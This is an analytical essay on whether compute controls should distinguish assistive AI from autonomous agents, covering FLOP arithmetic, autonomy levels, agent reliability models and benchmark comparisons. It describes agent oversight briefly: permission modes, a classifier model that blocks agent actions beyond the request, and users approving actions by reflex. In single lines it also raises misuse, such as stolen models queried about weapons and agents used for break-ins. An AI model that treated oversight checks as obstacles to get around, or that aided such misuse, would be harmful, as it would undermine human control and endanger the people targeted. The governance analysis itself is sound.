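# Should compute controls treat assistive AI and autonomous agents differently?

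## What compute controls limit, and how an assistant differs from an agent

Compute controls limit or supervise advanced artificial intelligence (AI) based on computing power. Some count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and others measure the performance of the chips that carry them out. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that the computing power used in training tends to rise with what the model can do, that the developer can estimate it before training begins, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. Because it is a crude proxy for a model's abilities, and even more so for its risks, they recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing.

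Such a count does not depend on how people later use the model, and those uses now vary widely. In November 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a language model open to ordinary subscribers. One subscriber may ask it to draft an email, then read the draft before sending it. This is assistive use, in which a person directs the AI step by step and checks its output before it takes effect. Another may give it a loosely described engineering job and leave it to work alone. This is autonomous deployment, in which an AI system carries out many steps and acts on the world without a person checking each one. Anthropic reports on its page *Claude Fable 5.2* that, in testing, the model could work on such jobs for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are further AI agents working on parts of the task. Both uses rely on the same training run, and the question is whether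 compute controls should still treat them differently.

The law has mostly not addressed this question. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging voluntary code, and found that all three use training compute and none attaches a duty to running the finished model. (The comparison leaves out export rules on chips, which measure something else.) In Ansari's view, this made sense when a few very long training runs determined what AI could do. It makes less sense now that developers can get more out of a finished model by running it longer on each problem, giving it tools and memory, or compressing it to fit on consumer hardware. Much of the case for separate rules depends on how much each of these methods adds, which has to be measured.

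### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which is the number of operations done each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a short word or part of one. What it has learned sits in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, the chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Hence the rule of thumb in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*: about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. Training costs more. After each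 forward pass through the model the computer makes a backward pass, to work out how to adjust the parameters, and that takes about twice as much arithmetic again. So:

- inference compute (running the finished model) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's "active" parameters are the ones that a given token uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's blocks, so *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts only active parameters.

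A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the 10²⁵ above which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Drafting an email with it, at 500 tokens for the request and the draft together, would take 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about a third of a second on one A100 at its full rated speed. A long unattended job that processes 10 million tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 20,000 times as much and nearly two hours' work for the same chip. Users would still have to run 4.5 million such jobs before they had used as much compute as training did.

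The rule underestimates the compute used in long jobs because a model also compares each new token with the text before it, which takes more compute as that text gets longer. By Erdil's formula, for a model with the size and shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this comparison adds about 2% to the basic compute per token when 1,000 tokens come before it. At 100,000 tokens, it adds nearly twice the basic amount. An agent's record of its own past steps can grow that long, while an email exchange seldom does.

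The line between training and inference is also not quite clear. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and keeps the best ten as training material. The compute for all 100 counts as training compute unless the samples are publicly accessible, even though generating them is inference. Compute used to test the model does not count, and the Act limits the total to compute used before deployment. Ansari's finding that the Act does not address inference therefore needs a small correction, because the European count includes inference that helps to make a model but excludes customers' use of it.

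### What each kind of control attaches to

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties or closer scrutiny begin. Current legal thresholds apply to the compute used in training. A developer that exceeds one must take steps such as notifying the authorities and testing the model, regardless of who the customers will be. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also bases whether a model counts as "general-purpose" on a lower training threshold of 10²³ FLOP and on whether the model can generate language, images or video.

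A compute cap is an amount of compute that no one may exceed. It could apply to a training run or to a running system. For instance, a regulator might limit an agent's token budget, which is the number of tokens it may use on one task before it is stopped. That would regulate use much more directly than a training threshold does. Whether it would restrain agents but not assistants depends on how many tokens each uses.

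A hardware threshold limits the performance or number of chips that a person or company may sell, export or run without permission. It is usually set in FLOP/s, because a chip has a speed but no fixed total number of operations. The revoked US order also included a similar rule, a duty to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. Heim and Koessler point out that such a duty is triggered merely by possessing the machines, which can run models as well as train them. The duty therefore applies before anyone has decided how to use the machines.

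### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act, see the result and continue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes four parts of an agent: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), tools such as email or expense software, and an environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

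In the company's example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether to look up the policy on the shared drive. With permission, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. Without the tools, the same model can read the receipts but cannot submit the claim.

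Only one of those four parts comes from a training run. A firm can rewrite the harness or connect a new tool in an afternoon without using any compute that a training threshold would count. But developers also train their models for agent work. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause and ask, and the European total includes compute of this kind.

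There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study counted as agents any AI systems with tools that let them take actions, like running code or sending messages. This definition is workable, but it includes systems that need a person's approval before every action. Having tools is different from working unsupervised, so a rule based on tools would not necessarily capture unsupervised operation.

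### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. Their main claim is that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is without changing its model, tools or environment. They grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

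| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user must have | Example as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it | Invocation or approval before any action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and freely edits what the agent produces | Power to take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator (despite its name) |
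| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent plans and does most of the work | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in for failures, passwords and consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

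Level 1 is clearly assistive use, and levels 4 and 5 are clearly autonomous deployment, but levels 2 and 3 are harder to classify. A consultant may feel fully in charge after setting the direction and commenting on the drafts, even though the agent took many steps in between that nobody checked.

A single task can also move up and down the scale without a change of model. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to replace an online shop's payment system. Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes, and the programmer starts in the one for planning, where the agent reads the code and writes a proposal but doesn't change the source files. The programmer rewrites two steps of the proposal, which is roughly a collaborator's role, and then approves the first edits one by one, as an operator would. Next, the programmer presses Shift+Tab to let the agent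 change files in the working folder without asking, and reviews the changes afterwards. This is closer to a consultant's role. A few more presses put the session into auto mode, where a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request. The programmer is now at most an approver. If the session had started with permission checks switched off, the agent would hardly ever ask for approval, and the programmer would be close to an observer, though still able to interrupt. These roles match the five levels only loosely.

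Other products work similarly. The approval settings in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, range from requiring approval for any command outside a trusted set to never requiring it.

People use these settings differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The typical stretch of work between stops stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that better models were not the only cause. These figures come from one company and cover one product, used mostly by programmers.

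From August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans began in auto mode unless the user had already chosen otherwise (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The change moved many users from approving individual actions to approving almost none, with no new training run. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the approvals had often meant little. Users accepted 97% of requests to carry out an action, many of them apparently by reflex, but rejected 39% of the plans put to them. A user who approves actions without reading them is no longer using the system as an assistant, even in a mode that requires approval.

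### Four narrower questions

We can divide the question of whether compute controls should distinguish assistive AI from autonomous agents into four narrower questions on which evidence exists.

1. Do agents need more capable models than assistants do? If so, a regulator could set a training threshold above the models that suffice for assistance and below those that can work alone. If one model serves for both, no figure for training compute will separate them.

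2. Do agents need more compute, and at which stage? Extra compute in training would appear in the totals that developers already have to estimate. Extra compute in running would not, and the instruments to consider would then be caps on running systems or limits on chips.

3. Do the two uses carry different risks? It is not enough that agents can do harm, since a person can also do harm with an assistant's help. Separate limits make sense if taking away the person's check adds a danger of its own, over and above whatever the model's abilities make possible in either use.

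4. Could a rule tell the uses apart? A regulator, or a cloud provider acting for one, may be able to observe chips, electricity, token counts and contracts. The programmer's afternoon turned on a few keypresses, and on how closely someone was reading.

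## Theoretical models of running compute and reliability

An agent that works alone for days uses far more compute than an assistant that drafts an email. Simple mathematical models can help estimate how far this extra running compute can replace training compute, and how reliable an AI system must be to work unsupervised. These models are rough, and some of their numbers come from older AI systems, but they help show which conclusions follow from arithmetic and which depend on measurement.

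### Replacing training with running

A system can use extra inference compute on one long chain of reasoning, or on many separate attempts from which it picks one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. Its theory reproduces a pattern often seen in tests, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

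Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers how extra inference compute affects compute thresholds. In his example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and gets the performance of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with a hundred times the threshold. The figures fit a rule of thumb from Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference compute is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, close to the three in the example.

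Ord thinks there is a limit to this. Many of the techniques reach a plateau, after which extra compute no longer improves the answers, and raising the plateau takes research. Running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the normal compute might waste most of it. But the plateaus have been rising. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so Ord expects the most capable systems to remain ones that took a lot of compute to train. He would therefore keep training thresholds but adjust them, perhaps by setting a lower one for models trained to exploit heavy inference.

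The earlier essay was more pessimistic. Ord wrote that training thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that also counted inference at deployment would depend on what each customer did with the model. Any rule that separates assistance from autonomous work has the same difficulty, because it also depends on how the model is used.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate roughly how much training compute can be saved by using more inference compute. For most tasks, two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute per request save about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance levels off. For maths and coding, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute save three to four of training compute. They caution that the experiments behind such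 estimates were designed for other purposes. Their illustration also assumes that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses 10¹¹ FLOP per request, which is only about enough for one token, and it counts the increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three orders of magnitude instead of four. The estimates don't depend on these figures, but Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add excess inference compute to a model's training total, and that calculation would need the correct units.

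Maths and coding probably stand out because wrong answers are cheap to detect. A program either passes its tests or fails them. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists rates for several techniques and has the same split. Where checking is cheap, repeated attempts can save up to three orders of training compute at a price of six orders of inference. Where checking is expensive, they save at most one order, for about one and a half of inference. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) comes to a similar result with a mathematical model simple enough to solve: extra inference beats extra training if the system can judge its own candidate answers well and the task is easy enough. (On one test of science questions, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the measured rate at 1.4 orders of inference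 per order of training.)

A developer who plans to run a model heavily still has reason to train it heavily. In the simplified model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training also makes each later retry more valuable, so the best split of a fixed budget puts more into training than its direct benefits alone would justify. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends that developers who expect to draw many answers per question train a smaller model on more data than usual. A smaller model uses less compute per answer, but training it does not necessarily use less, because of the extra data.

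### When the swap pays

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and compensates by raising the compute for each response from 10¹⁴ FLOP to 10¹⁷. Inference compute per response rises by three orders of magnitude to offset a cut of two orders in training compute, which is at the high-inference end of Pistillo and Villalobos's general range. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10¹⁴ FLOP is enough to generate the short email from the earlier example, and 10¹⁷ is enough for half a million tokens, or a thousand drafts of that email. An A100 chip at full speed would take a little over five minutes to generate them.

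The developer saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, but every response now takes more compute than it would have on the larger model. An ordinary response from the larger model would take 10¹⁵ FLOP rather than 10¹⁴, because the usual way to use a hundred times more training compute is to train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data. The smaller model therefore uses an extra 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per response, which cancels the training saving after a billion responses.

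| Responses over the model's life | Total FLOP: 10²⁶ in training, 10¹⁵ per response | Total FLOP: 10²⁴ in training, 10¹⁷ per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

A billion responses is not many for a popular service. Epoch AI quotes an old figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of about 100 billion tokens a day. At 500 tokens per response, that is 200 million responses a day, so the saving would last five days.

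A developer who expected a billion responses would choose neither design. If the exchange rate is constant between them, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that used 10¹⁶ FLOP per response would do the same work with a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth as much as either design. Epoch AI proves more generally that when a tenfold increase in training compute reduces inference compute about tenfold, total compute is lowest if the developer uses about the same amount for each. The trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*.

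So the swap suits a few important runs much better than mass service. Extra inference improves only the query at hand, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but users can save it for hard or valuable queries. Ord concludes that someone who steals a model and wants a few very good answers, for instance about getting hold of chemical or biological weapons, could easily afford the inference. A thousand responses at 10¹⁷ FLOP each total 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the smaller model.

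Both the few important runs and the mass service can involve either assistants or autonomous agents, though. A chemist may ask a model a single question that takes a great deal of compute and study the answer before acting on it, which is assistive use. A company may leave a million agents, each using little compute, to sort its incoming mail. A compute rule based on this arithmetic would therefore separate rare use from common use, rather than assistive use from autonomous use.

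If each task needs a hundred times more inference, a given stock of chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once, so a limit on chips would also limit the number of powerful agents running at the same time. But developers can spread inference over many sites and suppliers instead of using one giant data centre, so Ord expects chip export controls and data centre monitoring to become less effective. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that inference is a recurring cost that does not shrink per user as the number of users grows, but adds that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast. To the extent that better algorithms cause the fall, a fixed cap on compute per task would permit more capable agents each year.

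### Inference that goes back into training

Developers can also use inference to make training data, and Ord treats this separately because its consequences differ. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, so it played much better than the network alone. Two copies of this stronger player played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle began again.

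After 40 days, the program with search had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, the level of a professional. It could now do much of what had once required a long search, using very little compute per move.

If the same can be done with language models, an ability that first appears in long and expensive runs could later appear in a model that answers ordinary users immediately. A cap on running compute would then not cover that model, but a training threshold might, because the EU counts inference that produces training material toward training compute. Ord worries about timing, because the Act's duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the European market, and until then the company could use it internally with few outsiders knowing. In October 2025, he also thought the method might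 well stall for language models, and he knew of no laboratory that had made it work.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first only because they started from a very small amount. If the ratio holds for newer models, much of the further improvement from this kind of training will have to come from longer reasoning at deployment, which training compute thresholds do not count.

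### How errors multiply

The main argument for treating agents as more demanding than assistants concerns reliability. Suppose replacing an online shop's payment system takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and an agent gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the agent would complete the 100-step job only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing it, the agent would need about 99.9% reliability per step.

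If the programmer checks every step of a 100-step job and has the agent redo the bad ones, each step takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance of getting a step right. The job then takes n/p attempts, or about 101 at 99%. If the programmer checks only at the end and restarts the whole job whenever it has failed, the average is n/pⁿ, or 273 steps. With a weaker model that gets 95% of steps right, the figures are 105 and almost 17,000. The weaker model would therefore work well as an assistant on this job but would be impractical as an autonomous agent. *Agent Economics*, a post on an internet forum, similarly argues that if errors build up like this, an agent's financial cost per successful job grows exponentially with the job's length, while a human worker's grows in proportion to it.

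This is probably the best theoretical argument for a separate training threshold. If more training compute makes each step more reliable, there should be a range of compute in which models are good enough to assist but not to work unsupervised.

The width of that range depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the steps depend on each other. If a model answers 1,000 unrelated emails and gets 1% of them wrong, the other 990 are still fine. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a similar distinction when it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The second assumption is that the agent can't recover from its mistakes. An agent that runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the fault loses only a little time. If agents can recover like this, their reliability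 depends on the rate of mistakes that stay unnoticed, which may be much lower than the rate of all mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

Real jobs do not divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures them by time, building on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is predicted to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster.

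Ord supposes that the chance of a fatal error is the same for every minute of human working time. The success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, halving with each further 50% horizon. A task of length t succeeds with probability 0.5 raised to the power t/H, where H is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives:

- horizon at success rate p = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

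A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would then have a horizon of about 5.2 hours at an 80% success rate, 2.4 hours at 90% and 14 minutes at 99%. The amount of work a user can hand over therefore depends on how often they can accept failure.

In the spring of 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours, which the best models have since passed. METR published newer results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account, reports that leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. Under the formula, the 50% horizon is always about 69 times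 the 99% horizon, a difference of about six doublings. At the reported pace, AI would therefore take about 22 months to reach 99% reliability on tasks it now completes half the time. A threshold set between assistants and agents would need revising at least that often.

Ord offered some evidence for his assumption. His curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. This fit would be expected if long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can make the whole attempt fail, and if agents rarely recover, but it does not show that this is the cause.

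### If the risk of failure falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) soon challenged the assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

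On the new curve, the horizon at success rate p is H multiplied by (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k). For a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a k of 0.6, the horizon is 2.4 hours at 80%, 42 minutes at 90% and 50 seconds at 99%. A 64-hour task would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the constant rate. But under the corrected curve, agents are much less reliable on short jobs, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with one and rely on the result.

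Estimates of the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, are very uncertain. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts this horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and that the data are not enough to choose between them. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates of about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

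Human time may also be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. The 14-minute figure in Ord's original calculation falls in that range, so it could easily be 5 or 25 minutes instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower even the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

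A value of k below 1 may mean that agents recover from their mistakes, but Ord pointed out in his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if no agent corrects a mistake. If agents do recover, long unattended runs are safer than the step-by-step arithmetic implies. If the tasks merely differ in difficulty, a regulator would need to know which kind an agent was doing.

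### Buying reliability with a checker

So far the agent has had one attempt. Suppose instead that it can make k attempts and that a perfect checker recognises a correct result. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, seven attempts give a 99.2% chance of at least one success.

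With a perfect checker, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do 16-hour tasks with better than 99% reliability, using at most seven times the compute of a single attempt. If it stopped at the first success, it would need about two attempts on average. Assuming a constant failure rate, reaching 99% in one attempt would take a model with a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours, more than half a working year. A perfect checker nearly eliminates the range of compute in which a model can assist but not work alone.

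Attempts are not independent, however. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that mixed third, a single attempt at a random task succeeds 50% of the time, as before. With seven attempts, at least one succeeds only 66% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above two-thirds. This is one way the plateaus Ord describes can arise.

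An imperfect checker also limits reliability. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 95% are right. If only one attempt in ten is right, that figure drops to 69%. More attempts don't raise these percentages, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Reaching 99% when one attempt in ten is right would require a checker that accepts only about one in 900 wrong answers.

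Whether a system counts as autonomous depends partly on who or what checks its work. If a person reviews the finished work before it takes effect, the use is closer to assistive, but the reviewer may have to read work that would take a person 16 hours to produce. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a follow-up to the forum post on costs, argues that if failure rates do fall during a task, checking becomes the main constraint on what agents can profitably do. An automated test costs much less than human review and needs nobody present, but it finds only the faults its author thought of. Another AI model can check work that has no test, but it adds to the inference bill and, if it resembles the agent, may accept the mistakes the agent tends to make.

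In theory, a good automatic check can sometimes replace additional training in making a model reliable enough for unattended work, but how easily it can do so varies by field. Software has plenty of tests, so agents should become usable there with less training compute than in contract negotiation, for example. A single training threshold for all agents would therefore take effect too late for software or too early for contract negotiation.

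Retrying also requires that failed attempts do no damage. An agent can write a program seven times in a closed test environment and release the version that works, but each payment it sends to the wrong account does harm. When an action cannot be undone, reliability depends on the success rate of a single attempt, and the less favourable formulas apply.

Those formulas are no reason to worry less about deliberate misuse. A company that lets an agent manage its accounts unsupervised suffers the consequences of every failure, so it has reason to wait for a reliable one. A criminal who uses an agent to try to break into a thousand companies may not mind failing at 990 of them, and a successful login is enough to confirm that a break-in worked.

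## Comparisons of released models by training compute and ability

If the reliability argument for a separate training threshold is right, the lead of models trained with more compute should be largest on long tasks. Researchers can check this because well over a hundred released models now have scores on common tests and at least rough estimates of their training compute.

### Scores at the same token budget

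In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared released models' training compute and ability directly, as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team proposes strict limits on training. Ruiloba Portilla matched test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests were GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), AIME 2025 (competition maths), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla then sorted the runs into bands by training compute and number of tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

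At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. In every half-year of releases, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could generally use more of them, but the gain from extra tokens showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance still takes a lot of compute both to train a model and to run it, so training thresholds remain useful.

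The plateaus in this data may not be ceilings for any one model, because the runs that used the most tokens often came from different models than the runs in the middle. Some of those high-token models may simply use more tokens than they need. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts filtered by a checker, which in theory can compensate most for a weaker model.

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that training with one order of magnitude less compute requires about 1.4 orders more inference comes from one point on one test. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is less than the estimated 1.4. The training bands are also half an order wide, so models in bands one order apart could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders.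 On the long-document test, one order more training compute reduced the tokens needed by about one order.

Tokens also vary in how much compute they take. By the usual recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute. If the GPQA models followed that recipe, the less trained ones used 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. Making up for a smaller training run would then take much less compute than the published 1.4 implies. However, real models depart from the recipe, so this correction is uncertain too. Ruiloba Portilla finds that, relative to the recommended size, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months, as developers train smaller models on more data.

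### Two models released together

None of those four tests involves agent work. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on a wider set of tests that includes some agent tasks. OpenAI released both in August 2025, so differences in their results can't be due to developer or release date. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninefold difference. They are much closer in compute per token, with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters. Users can set either model's reasoning effort to low or high, and high effort uses more tokens.

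The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of programming problems from scientific research, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to handle customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model is capable of solving the easier tests, while extra thinking helps on the harder ones only if a model has had more training. An independent ranking of the tests by difficulty roughly fits this explanation.

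The ratio of 5.15 is fragile. Each model's gain comes from two points, one at low effort and one at high, which leaves no way to estimate the noise. The ratio also becomes very large whenever the smaller model gains almost nothing.

Even at face value, this pair of models gives little support to the claim that agents in particular need larger training runs. If using tools took more training than answering questions, the larger model should have pulled further ahead on tau2-bench as the token budget grew. Instead it pulled ahead on SciCode, whose problems a scientist could equally work through with an assistant. Task difficulty seems to matter more than whether the model acts on its own. But the customer-service requests in tau2-bench are fairly short, so the test can't rule out a separate effect of task length.

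### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Training compute has also become a weaker guide to which models are the most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

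In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the total includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶.

A Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it did not limit its own pace. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a threshold on single runs covers only part of that compute.

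### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan was responding to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the pretraining losses of the company's models and suggested basing shared limits partly on them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At one quarter, the loss would be 1.39 and the perplexity would be 4.

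OpenAI measured its models' losses on its own code. Anthropic then compared those losses with scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 reports these figures, and Epoch AI publishes its own scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (May 2024 version) |
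| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's scores also rank o3 higher, and the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5.

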